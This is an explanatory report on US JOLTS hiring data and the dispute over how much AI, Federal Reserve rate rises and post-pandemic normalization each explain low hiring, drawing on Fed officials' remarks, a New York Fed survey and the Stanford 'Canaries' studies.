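# JOLTS hiring data and the debate over AI's role in the low-hire US labor market

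## What the survey measures and how hiring fell from 2022 to 2024

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is a monthly survey of US employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, uses it to estimate how many jobs are open, how many people employers hire and how many people leave. The better-known monthly payroll figure gives only the net change in employment, and the same net change can result from many hires and departures or from few. Since 2024 there have been unusually few. In October 2026, employers hired 5.4 million people, or 3.4 percent of employment, and laid off or discharged 1.6 million, or 1.0 percent, according to the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026).

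Low hiring and low layoffs are an unusual combination, because hiring normally collapses in recessions, when layoffs rise. The hires rate fell to its record low of 2.8 percent in June 2009, at the bottom of the Great Recession, and the layoffs rate peaked at 2.0 percent the same year. The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) pointed out that by December 2025 the hires rate was back within half a percentage point of that record, but the layoffs rate was only 1.1 percent. In *A JOLTing Labor Market Situation?*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, O'Trakoun (2026) compared hiring with unemployment. Before the pandemic, low hiring coincided with high unemployment so regularly that a hires rate of 3.3 percent would have implied an unemployment rate between 6 and 10 percent. The actual unemployment rate in January 2026 was 4.3 percent.

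Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire labor market, a phrase close to one that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used in September 2025. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026), "low-fire" is a misnomer because it has little to do with dismissals for cause. Some people use it to mean that layoffs are low, and others to mean that all separations are low, including quits, which usually far outnumber layoffs. In this report, "low-hire, low-fire" means that the hires rate and the layoffs rate are both low. Such a market is fairly safe for people with jobs but hard for others to enter. In December 2025, about a quarter of the unemployed had been jobless for at least 27 weeks, the highest share in nearly four years, according to the St. Louis Fed.

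Three explanations dominate the dispute. The first is that employers may be leaving positions unfilled because AI now does part of the work, or because they expect it to. The second is that the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate steeply from 2022, which made expansion more expensive. The third is post-pandemic normalization, meaning that hiring fell because the unusual boom of 2021 and 2022 ended. These can all be true at once, so most of the argument is about how much each contributed and when, and most of it starts from JOLTS data.

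### How the Bureau collects and calculates the figures

JOLTS covers private employers outside farming and all levels of civilian government. The Bureau of Labor Statistics draws a random sample of about 21,000 establishments, stratified by ownership, region, industry and size, from its list of more than 9.1 million. An establishment is a single physical location, so a large company can appear in the sample several times or not at all. Most sampled establishments stay in the survey for 36 months, according to the survey's chapter in the Bureau's *Handbook of Methods*.

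Participation in the survey is voluntary, and fewer employers now take part. The response rate fell from 68 percent in April 2014 to 33.2 percent a decade later, according to *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter of the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. At that rate, about 7,000 establishments represent the whole economy. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias, which arises only if the employers who respond differ from those who don't. Very new firms are a separate problem because a start-up takes about a year to reach the Bureau's list, and until then the Bureau models its hiring from past patterns.

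The definitions, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* sets out, are broader than everyday usage in some places and narrower in others. A hire is any addition to an establishment's payroll during the month. That takes in seasonal staff, people whom an employer recalls after a layoff of more than seven days, and transfers from another site of the same company. An opening counts only if a specific position exists on the last business day of the month, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The rates follow from these counts:

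- hires rate = hires during the month ÷ employment × 100
- quits rate = quits during the month ÷ employment × 100
- layoffs rate = layoffs and discharges during the month ÷ employment × 100
- job openings rate = openings on the last business day ÷ (employment + openings) × 100

FRED's *Hires* series, from the St. Louis Fed's online database, shows 5.365 million hires in October 2026. The Bureau does not publish an employment count from JOLTS itself, but scales the survey to the much larger payroll survey, the Current Employment Statistics. If payroll employment is 158 million, the hires rate is 5.365 ÷ 158 × 100, or 3.4 percent. Because published rates are rounded, any payroll total between about 155.5 and 160 million would give the same rate. At 158 million jobs, a change of a tenth of a percentage point equals roughly 158,000 hires a month.

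The Bureau revises these numbers more than casual users tend to assume. It publishes a first estimate after 11 to 17 business days of collection, updates it a month later as late reports arrive, and each March revises the previous five years of data. The revisions for 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) lowered the hires count in eleven of twelve months, by as much as 205,000 in August. A year later, the annual revision cut the 2025 hires rate from 3.4 to 3.3 percent. KPMG's *Job openings rise, layoffs fall* (2026) called that change marginal, which it was for the economy as a whole, but commentators have based stories about AI on monthly movements of that size.

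Sampling error is the more serious obstacle to studying particular industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median standard errors for 2025 by industry and census region* gives the hires rate a standard error of 0.102 percentage points for the whole economy, 0.354 for professional and business services and 0.422 for information. *Reliability of JOLTS Estimates*, also from the Bureau, multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get a 90 percent confidence interval, so the margin is about 0.17 points either way for the whole economy, 0.58 for professional and business services and 0.69 for information.

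The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hires levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* lists a hires rate in information of 2.2 percent in July 2026 and 3.4 percent in September, an apparent increase of half in two months. By the Bureau's own test, the difference is not significant, because with a margin of plus or minus 0.69 the two intervals overlap, running from about 1.5 to 2.9 and from 2.7 to 4.1. Annual averages are steadier and the better guide for small industries, but an unlucky sample can still skew them because the same establishments report month after month.

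### Why hires fall when people stop quitting

The counts obey a simple identity:

change in employment = hires − separations

Separations are quits, layoffs and discharges, and a small remainder of retirements, deaths and transfers. Rearranged, the identity gives the number of hires:

hires = change in employment + quits + layoffs and discharges + other separations

An office that keeps its staff at 100 hires three people a month if three quit. If only two quit, it hires two, and its hires rate falls by a third even though no job has disappeared. Moves between employers strengthen the effect. Someone who changes companies counts as a quit at the old employer and a hire at the new one. The old employer then looks for a replacement, who may come from a third company, so one person's decision to stay can remove several hires from the total.

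The hires rate fell from 4.4 percent in March 2022 to 3.3 percent in December 2025, according to the monthly series that the data service DBnomics publishes as *All areas*. Annual counts show where the drop came from. The 2025 counts are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and the 2022 hires are from its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2024).

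| Millions | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 76.8 | 63.0 | −13.8 |
| Quits | 50.5 | 38.0 | −12.5 |
| Layoffs and discharges | 17.6 | 21.2 | +3.6 |
| Other separations | 4.1 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| Hires minus all separations | 4.6 | 0.2 | −4.4 |

The drop in quits equals about nine tenths of the drop in hires. Slower job growth reduced hires by another 4.4 million, while a rise in layoffs, which employers partly offset with new hiring, added back 3.6 million. Layoffs rose from an exceptionally low level to 1.1 percent of employment, just under the 1.2 percent of 2019, although the term "low-fire" can suggest that they fell.

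It would be a mistake to read the table as proof that workers caused the slump in hiring. People quit when they have somewhere to go, and if employers open fewer positions, for whatever reason, quits fall and replacement hiring falls after them. The table does show that most of the missing hires are missing moves rather than missing jobs. An employer that lets AI do a departing worker's tasks and leaves the chair empty would show up in the bottom row, as lower net growth, and that row also holds every other reason for employers not to expand. (The identity is not an independent check on the data, either. Each month the Bureau adjusts hires and separations so that the gap between them stays close to the change in the payroll survey.)

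### What JOLTS leaves out

The Bureau publishes JOLTS by industry, region and employer size, but not by occupation or age, and the survey has no question about AI. It counts a programmer at a bank under finance and a receptionist at a software company under information. If employers had stopped hiring junior programmers and hired the same number of experienced ones instead, the hires rate would not change. The survey also does not separate people hired out of unemployment from people hired away from competitors, so it is a weak measure of how hard it is for someone without a job to find one.

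The industry categories are rough too. Information includes software publishers and web platforms, but also publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications. Many firms that design computer systems for clients fall under professional and business services, along with law offices, consultancies, cleaning contractors, security companies and temporary help agencies. Temporary help agencies have a large effect on turnover in that category because the Bureau counts their workers at the agency rather than where they work.

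KPMG's commentary on the January 2026 figures is a fair example of how AI enters the discussion. Openings in professional and business services had fallen to 977,000, below a million for the first time since April 2020, and KPMG's economist Matthew Nestler wrote that firms were reorganizing their workforces around generative AI. He also noted that employment had dropped in the sector's administrative and waste services, which probably held openings down. Hires in the sector rose that month. Nestler may be right about the reorganizing, but JOLTS data cannot show it.

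### The fall in total and by industry

O'Trakoun's January-to-January comparisons imply a hires rate of about 4.1 percent in 2023, 3.6 percent in 2024, and 3.3 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The whole 0.8-point drop had therefore happened by January 2025, more than half of it during 2023. In the DBnomics series, the rate had already fallen from 4.6 percent in November 2021 to 4.0 percent in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI did not cause that earlier decline.

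The industries look less orderly. The table below gives the hires rate each January in percent, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as revised one year on, except for January 2026, which is a first estimate. (This is why the total for 2024 is 3.5 and not O'Trakoun's 3.6.)

| Industry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Information | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
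| Professional and business services | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Retail trade | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Between January 2023 and January 2025, hiring rates fell most in hotels, restaurants, shops and factories. The rate in leisure and hospitality fell by 2.1 percentage points, nearly a third. The declines in leisure and hospitality, retail, manufacturing and health care were large enough to pass the Bureau's overlap test, but those in information and in professional and business services were not. AI use is high in these last two sectors, so they should have had the steepest drops if AI had driven the fall in hiring.

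However, most of the decline in the information sector's hires rate came before the table begins. The rate averaged 3.5 percent in 2022 and 2.5 percent in 2023, and in January 2023 the sector's employers hired 69,000 people while 103,000 left. In professional and business services, the rate fell from 5.5 to 4.7 percent between the same two years. Both rates fell more than the rate for the whole economy, which went from 4.2 to 3.8 percent. The timing is early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was two months old in January 2023, but it fits a different explanation involving technology firms.

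### Normalization and the 2019 benchmark

The case for post-pandemic normalization starts from how unusually high hiring was during the boom. Employers who had shed staff in the spring of 2020 rushed to rebuild, and the hires rate reached 6.1 percent that May and still averaged 4.3 percent in 2021. Openings reached a record 12.2 million in March 2022. With that many vacancies to choose from, workers quit at a rate of 2.8 percent in 2022, compared with 2.3 percent in 2019, and most of those quits left a position to refill. On this view, hires would have fallen once employers had caught up and workers had settled, even without AI or the Federal Reserve.

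A return to normal can explain the fall in the hires rate only down to its normal level, though, and the natural benchmark is 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. The rate averaged 3.9 percent that year and, consistent with normalization, 3.8 percent in 2023. It then fell to 3.4 percent in 2024 and 3.3 percent in 2025. Of the 0.9-point fall between 2022 and 2025, the first 0.3 points returned the rate to its 2019 level and the other 0.6 took it below. Measured from the 4.4 percent of March 2022, normalization could explain nearly half of the fall. Employers made about 70 million hires in 2019 and 63 million in 2025, even though they had more people on their payrolls in 2025.

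Hiring is also low compared with its longer-run average, which matters because 2019 came at the end of a long expansion and may be too high a benchmark. The rate of 3.3 percent is 0.4 points below the 3.7 percent average from the end of 2000 to the end of 2024, a period that includes three recessions and the slow recovery after 2009. Before the pandemic, the rate was last around 3.3 percent between 2011 and 2013, when unemployment was still high. The normal rate may itself have drifted down, as the Cleveland Fed argues based on a decades-long decline in labor market fluidity, but that is a different explanation from the end of a boom.

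A better defense is that a boom brings forward hiring that would otherwise have happened later. Workers who changed jobs in 2021 or 2022 had less reason to move again in 2024, and firms that had hired too many people could stop hiring for a while. If so, the hires rate should fall below normal and then recover. This seems plausible to me as an explanation for 2023 and 2024, but less so with each further year that the rate stays at 3.3 or 3.4 percent.

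Technology firms are the usual example of over-hiring. Many added staff while lockdowns pushed work and shopping online, then had too many people once customers returned to their old habits. JOLTS rates for the information industry fit this account. Subtracting each year's average monthly separations rate from its average monthly hires rate and multiplying by twelve gives a rough measure of growth. By this measure, the industry shrank by about 7 percent in 2020, grew by about 14 percent over 2021 and 2022, and shrank by about 2 percent in 2023. The figures are approximate because the rates are rounded, but they imply that the industry was larger at the end of 2023 than before the pandemic, so employers with surplus staff could have continued to limit hiring into 2024.

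Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the hiring decline in professional and business services. By the same calculation, the sector grew only about 8 percent over 2021 and 2022 and did not shrink in 2023. Yet its hires rate in 2023 was 4.7 percent, already well below the 2019 average of 5.4 percent. Most of that year's decline matches a fall in the quits rate from 3.3 to 2.7 percent, whereas in information more of the decline came from growth ending. The quits rate in professional and business services kept falling, to 2.3 percent in 2025, compared with 3.0 percent in 2019.

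## 2025: AI becomes a proposed cause of low hiring

AI became a regular part of the discussion in the summer of 2025, which Deutsche Bank called "the summer AI turned ugly" (Fortune, 2025). In August, Stanford economists published a paper on falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The hires rate had already stopped falling by then, so for the economy as a whole, AI was proposed more to explain why hiring was not recovering than why it had fallen.

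### Powell: "probably a factor"

On September 17, 2025, a reporter asked Jerome Powell whether AI was already reducing demand for workers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025), Powell thought AI was having some effect but was "not the main thing driving it", and he called this view "a bit of a guess". He said that employers who used to recruit new college graduates might now be able to use AI more, which "may be part of the story", but that the whole economy had also slowed. AI was "probably a factor", he said, but it was hard to say how big.

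Powell was more definite about immigration. When another reporter asked whether tariffs were hurting employment, he replied that the change in immigration mattered much more, because the supply of workers had almost stopped growing. Roytburg (2025), in *Powell isn’t being subtle about Trump, immigration and the employment disaster*, took this to mean that Powell was tying the weak job market directly to the president's policy. But Powell said at the same press conference that he was only comparing immigration with tariffs, and that demand for workers had slowed perhaps more than supply.

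By October 29, Powell was putting more weight on labor supply. In MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), he attributed the weaker job market mostly to the drop in new workers, through lower immigration and labor force participation. He also noted that many companies were announcing layoffs or hiring pauses, often mentioning AI. He said these announcements "could absolutely have implications for job creation", but he did not yet see an effect in new claims for unemployment benefits. Fortune (2025) went further than his words, reporting that he had connected near-zero job creation at least partly to AI.

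Powell said much the same on December 10, according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Fed Chair Jerome Powell Press Conference* (2025). He said that companies were citing AI and saying they would not hire for a long time, but that AI was not showing up in layoffs.

Unemployment claims are a good check on whether AI is causing layoffs but a poor one on whether it is holding back hiring. A company that leaves a position empty generates no claim, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file one. Powell's evidence was therefore of little use for assessing the hiring freezes companies were announcing.

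The cause of low hiring mattered for interest rates. The Fed cut its policy rate at all three of these meetings, to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent by December. Powell argued that lower rates would support demand and therefore hiring. They would help hiring much less if the cause was a shortage of workers or AI taking over jobs.

### Waller: from attrition to "AI is stalling hiring"

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who was then a candidate to succeed Powell, gave AI a larger role. On October 15, he said in *Innovation at the Speed of AI* (Waller 2025) that retailers were cutting back on call-center and IT staff. Most were doing so by not replacing people who left, though a number of them said they might cut jobs in 2026. The next day, according to the market news site investingLive, he said chief executives were reluctant to hire because of uncertainty over tariffs and over what AI might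 do for productivity.

A month later, Waller's *The Case for Continuing Rate Cuts* (2025) disputed the idea that a shortage of workers explained the slowdown. Employment growth falls whether labor supply or demand shrinks, so Waller used wages, vacancies and quits to judge which had fallen more. If supply had, employers would compete for scarce workers, wages would rise faster, vacancies would increase and more people would quit for better-paid jobs. If demand had, the opposite would happen. Waller saw no acceleration in wages and no increase in vacancies or quits, and concluded that demand had fallen more.

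Two of this test's measures, openings and quits, come from JOLTS. The test is sensible, but it can only separate supply from demand, and high interest rates, tariffs and AI could each weaken demand and produce the same result. Waller said that many businesses might be shrinking their staffs because of "actual or anticipated" productivity gains from AI. But he was less specific about the layoffs that executives were starting to plan: "It could be AI-related. It could be a lot of other things" (*Waller calls on Fed to cut rates as layoff risks rise*, The Star, 2025).

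Waller dropped that caution at the Yale CEO Summit on December 17. *Fed chair contender Christopher Waller says weak jobs data is strengthening* (Brady, 2025) quoted him as saying that "AI is stalling hiring" while arguing that the Fed could keep cutting rates without reviving inflation. His evidence came from chief executives, who told him they were not hiring because "we're waiting to try to figure out what happens with AI", The Independent reported.

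Conversations like these can reveal a change before it shows up in the statistics, but they aren't a representative sample. Executives may also prefer talking about AI to talking about weak sales. The Wall Street Journal's *Companies Are Outlining Plans for 2026. Hiring Isn't One of Them* listed worries about the economy and excess staff from pandemic hiring alongside the belief that AI could do more of the work.

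### Three ways AI could lower hiring

In these remarks Waller described three different mechanisms, which have different implications for how long low hiring would last.

The most familiar explanation is substitution, in which AI does the work of a would-be hire, as in the retailers' call centers. If substitution were widespread, companies should be producing more with the same staff. That pattern appeared in the third quarter of 2025, when output rose at an annual rate of 5.4 percent while hours worked rose 0.5 percent. But the economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that this was not yet "AI-led in a narrow sense" and credited years of efficiency drives, tighter cost control and delayed hiring at a time of high costs and high interest rates. Powell also thought it too early to credit generative AI, since productivity growth had picked up before AI could have caused it.

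An employer who suspects that AI will soon do a job has a reason to delay filling it, even if AI turns out not to work. Recruiting and training someone costs money, and so does letting them go a year later, while leaving the position open costs little when sales are slow. The delayed hiring could return quickly if AI falls short, or employers could use AI instead of hiring if it doesn't.

AI spending can also crowd out recruitment. At the London event, Waller said that some businesses were freezing recruitment to pay for AI investment, according to investingLive. A company with a limited budget that spends its money on computing may go without salespeople or lawyers, even if AI cannot do their work. This mechanism overlaps with the interest-rate explanation, because a company that can borrow cheaply has less need to choose between AI and hiring.

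JOLTS data cannot separate substitution, waiting and crowding out, since each would reduce openings and hires without necessarily raising layoffs. Comparing occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or speed up, should detect substitution and much of the waiting. It could miss crowding out, which may affect jobs with no exposure.

### What employers told the New York Fed

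The best direct evidence at the time came from an August 2025 survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reported that 40 percent of service firms had used AI in the previous six months, up from 25 percent a year earlier, and that 26 percent of manufacturers had. These figures exclude firms that used AI only to search for information. The New York Fed asked the firms using AI what they had done with their workforces because of it and what they expected to do. The table shows percentages of firms that had used AI or, for the next six months, of firms that planned to use it.

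| Because of AI, firms | Services, past 6 months | Services, next 6 months | Manufacturing, past 6 months | Manufacturing, next 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Hired fewer workers | 12 | nearly 25 | 0 | close to 10 |
| Hired more workers | 11 | 10–15 | 7 | 10–15 |
| Retrained workers | just over 33 | nearly 50 | 14 | nearly 50 |

The 12 percent of AI-using service firms that hired fewer people make up only about 5 percent of all service firms, and nearly as many hired more. These are counts of firms rather than jobs, so one large employer that stops recruiting can outweigh many small ones that add a specialist. The cuts in hiring were mostly in jobs that require a college degree, which fits recent graduates' complaints, but the extra hiring was mostly in such jobs too.

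Employers' expectations were much more pessimistic than their experience, but those expectations have been poor predictors. About the same share of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI in 2024 as in 2025, and very few of them did after the 2024 survey. The New York Fed published these shares without the number of firms they were based on, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

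The question about past hiring mainly captures firms replacing workers with AI. A firm that froze recruitment while deciding whether to adopt AI was not yet a user, so it would not be among the 12 percent. Waller could therefore be right that firms were delaying hiring, even though few reported that using AI had reduced it.

### The 44 percent drop in the information industry

In December 2025, Scheid (2025), writing for S&P Global, cited JOLTS figures showing that employers in the information industry had hired 72,000 people in October, nearly 44 percent fewer than in January 2022. They had laid off or discharged 48,000, compared with 20,000 at the start of 2024.

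The 44 percent depends heavily on the starting month. It implies about 129,000 hires in January 2022. In an industry of roughly 3 million jobs, that is a hires rate of about 4.3 percent, well above even the 3.5 percent average for 2022. The October 2025 figure works out at about 2.4 percent, and the average for 2023 was already 2.5 percent. Almost all of the decline had therefore happened by the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Measured from January 2023, when the industry hired about 69,000 people, there was no decline at all. (The 69,000 probably comes from a different round of revisions, since Scheid described 72,000 as matching the lowest month since January 2022.)

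The usual margin of sampling error, 0.69 percentage points, equals about 20,000 hires in an industry of this size. The drop from 129,000 is too large to be noise, but a difference of a few thousand between 2023 and 2025 is too small to indicate a real change.

In October 2025, the information industry laid off 48,000 workers, about 1.6 percent of its jobs, compared with about 1.1 percent in the whole economy, so it had above-average layoffs as well as low hiring. Layoffs could have risen because AI was replacing people, but also because companies were still shedding staff they had hired in the boom or cutting payroll to pay for data centers. Separating these causes would require comparing workers whose employers face the same conditions but whose jobs differ in what AI can do, and JOLTS cannot provide that comparison.

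Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed, one of the economists Scheid interviewed, pointed to entry-level coding and general tech jobs, where postings had fallen especially far. She could not tell whether AI was the direct cause but found it reasonable to believe that it was "at least part of the story". She did not think AI was replacing many jobs yet, but suggested that massive investment aimed at replacing them "might be displacing hiring", which is the crowding-out mechanism.

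Guy Berger of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, saw some evidence that AI was affecting entry-level jobs, probably most in software. He was unsure how much it mattered in aggregate or relative to the business cycle. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, was the most skeptical. He thought that sluggish hiring was holding young workers back and that people might be overstating AI's part in it.

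Ullrich's job-postings data show where demand fell, which JOLTS can't. But Zhao's explanation would also predict a steep fall in coding jobs, because software companies hired heavily during the boom.

### Barr and Waller in early 2026

On February 17, 2026, another Fed governor, Barr (2026), reviewed the research in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* and found no substantial effect of AI on total employment or unemployment so far. He said AI might be starting to hurt young people early in their careers in some sectors, but companies seemed to be moving and retraining workers rather than laying them off. He cited the same New York Fed survey that Waller had used in October. Waller had also stressed the firms that were scaling back hiring, but Barr stressed that many more planned to retrain their staff. He also cited a Census Bureau survey in which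 only 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, were using AI in December 2025.

Barr's assessment more reliably reflects what researchers had measured by then. It doesn't refute what the chief executives told Waller, because a hiring pause by companies that were still undecided would be hard to detect in studies of AI use.

Waller soon shifted his emphasis. In *Labor Market Data* on February 23, Waller (2026) still described the job market as weak and said that payroll employment had probably fallen in 2025, although the labor force had grown by 2.9 million. Answering questions that day, he listed AI among the reasons hiring might stay weak, according to the news feed Metals Mine (2026).

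By April 17, Waller was giving much more weight to labor supply. In *One Transitory Shock After Another*, Waller (2026) said that net immigration had dropped from 2.3 million in 2024 to around 400,000 in 2025. This drop and an aging population were holding labor force growth at about zero, so the economy needed almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. He still considered the labor market vulnerable. He said employers were keeping workers because they remembered how hard it had been to find them after the pandemic, and this time he attributed their reluctance to hire to the uncertain outlook, without naming AI as a reason.

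Lower immigration can explain why so few new jobs were enough to keep unemployment steady in 2025, but it explains the low hires rate less well. Hiring was already this low in January 2025, after a year of high immigration. If a shortage of workers had been the main constraint since then, wage growth, openings and quits should have risen, according to the test Waller proposed in November. But in April he reported that openings were still edging lower.

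## Early 2026: economists test AI against interest rates

JOLTS does not break down hiring by occupation or experience, so economists testing the AI explanation turned to other records. Payroll records show each worker's occupation and age. Job postings show what employers want before they hire, and unemployment claims record each claimant's last occupation. Researchers can use any of these to check whether and when occupations with high AI exposure began to do worse than others.

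The timing argument depends on whether hiring in AI-exposed occupations weakened after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 or only after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The March increase was the Fed's first since 2018, and by July 2023 it had raised its policy rate from near zero to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent. If hiring weakened in the spring of 2022, ChatGPT cannot have started the decline. If it weakened only after November, interest rates could still be the cause, because they were still rising and take time to affect hiring.

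Most of these studies measure exposure with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The ratings estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that workers could do in half the time or less with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 0 for packaging-machine operators to 1 for mathematicians.

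### The "Canaries" paper

The dispute began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), a Stanford paper first released in August 2025 and last revised in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and tracked employment in each by age. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The estimated relative decline for young workers was 13 percent in the first version and 16 percent in the November 2025 version.

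Both percentages come from a model with firm-time controls, which adjust for anything that raises or lowers a firm's employment across the board in a given month. The model therefore compares the number of young people in a firm's most exposed jobs with the number in its least exposed jobs. If a bank stops all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, both groups shrink in proportion and the controls remove the effect. But if the bank stops hiring junior analysts but keeps hiring for other jobs, the effect stays in the estimate, whatever the bank's reason.

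The gap came from weaker hiring rather than more dismissals. Separation rates fell after 2022 for young workers in general, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This is the low-hire, low-fire pattern, with hiring weakest where AI exposure is high.

### The case for interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They analyzed 238 million online job postings collected by Lightcast. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. On their account, employment dropped later because people kept leaving after employers had stopped replacing them.

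They also doubted that companies could have acted so fast. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in the Stanford data had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting companies build ChatGPT into their own software that March, and it did not release a business version until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. This is strong evidence that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a large scale in early 2023. It is weaker evidence against the idea that employers delayed hiring to see what AI could do, since they could do that without a working product. But waiting for better versions of ChatGPT cannot explain any decline in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

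Iscenko and Curto Millet used a hypothetical occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 to explain why higher interest rates would hurt the young in particular. Suppose there are 100 workers at each age, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 100 workers who were 25 turn 26 and leave the 22–25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by a quarter, from 400 to 300. The 26–30 group loses its 100 oldest members but gains the 100 who have just turned 26, so it stays at 500. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages therefore looks as if it targets the young.

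The example explains why young workers suffer in any hiring slowdown, but not why they suffered more in exposed occupations, unless hiring fell further there for some reason other than AI. In this example, a freeze confined to 2022 would also have left no gap by 2026, because workers aged 22 to 25 in mid-2026 were 18 to 21 in mid-2022. If the gap is still there, hiring must have stayed weak after 2022.

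The postings offer some support for a general slowdown. Junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI had mainly replaced beginners, junior postings should have fallen more.

The link to interest rates is less certain. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet called these sectors the most sensitive to capital costs and economic uncertainty. But the figures don't measure how those sectors respond to interest rates, and most workers in the top fifth are in other sectors. Postings for exposed occupations also dropped more than those for less exposed ones in early 2020, before generative AI could have been the reason. That suggests exposed occupations are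 sensitive to downturns, although the pandemic was not a typical one.

### The Stanford reply and the paper both sides cite

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* on February 9 that, with firm-time controls, the relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs becomes noticeable only in 2024. They accepted that the earlier decline was probably due at least partly to other factors.

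This concession matters for the national hires rate because more than half of the rate's fall between January 2023 and January 2025 happened during 2023, before the Stanford economists' best-controlled estimates show any clear effect of AI exposure.

They kept their position on interest rates. They found that occupations with more AI exposure were on average less sensitive to rates, and that the most exposed occupations lost more young workers than average whether their rate sensitivity was high or low. They took their measure of sensitivity from the same research that Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited for the opposite view.

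That research, *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), estimates how unemployment in 32 occupation groups responds to changes in the policy rate. Because the Federal Reserve sets rates in response to the economy, a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. Zens and colleagues therefore isolated rate changes that the Fed's usual response to prices and employment does not explain. The workers hit hardest were those whose tasks are easy to automate or offshore, and those with the lowest skills.

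Iscenko and Curto Millet took the 2020 paper's phrase "easily automated" as support for a link between AI exposure and rate sensitivity. But the phrase refers to routine work, the repetitive and standardized tasks that earlier machines and software took over. A packaging-machine operator does routine work but has an AI exposure score of 0. Many mathematicians and programmers have high scores and do the kind of skilled work that economists expected technology to complement at the time. Office work, however, can be both routine and highly exposed to language models.

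The Stanford economists instead obtained the estimates for each occupation group and compared them with AI exposure scores. The two were negatively correlated. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little AI exposure. This is a better use of the paper because it tests the link rather than inferring it from similar wording.

The comparison undermines the claim that AI-exposed jobs are generally the rate-sensitive ones, but it cannot rule out that the unusually steep rate rises of 2022 and 2023 hurt young programmers. The estimates cover broad occupation groups, do not separate young workers from older ones, and measure unemployment rather than hiring. They also rely on rate changes before 2020, which worked mostly through goods-producing industries.

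### What the August 2026 revision changed

The latest version of *Canaries* reports a larger gap and more reasons for caution. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

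The 19 percent gap comes from a simple comparison without firm-time controls, so it does not update the earlier 16 percent estimate. By the same simple comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

The estimates with firm-time controls became weaker after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the first release's sample rules, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is close to one percent for changes this small) and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8 log points. Looser rules, which admit more small firms, give a statistically significant decline of 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth. The estimates with firm-time controls, which best remove company-wide shocks, still point to a decline but are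 much less robust than the headline number.

Other tests compare whole occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, after adjusting for other features of the occupations.

| Adjusting for | Relative decline, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
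| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Both of these and remote work | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

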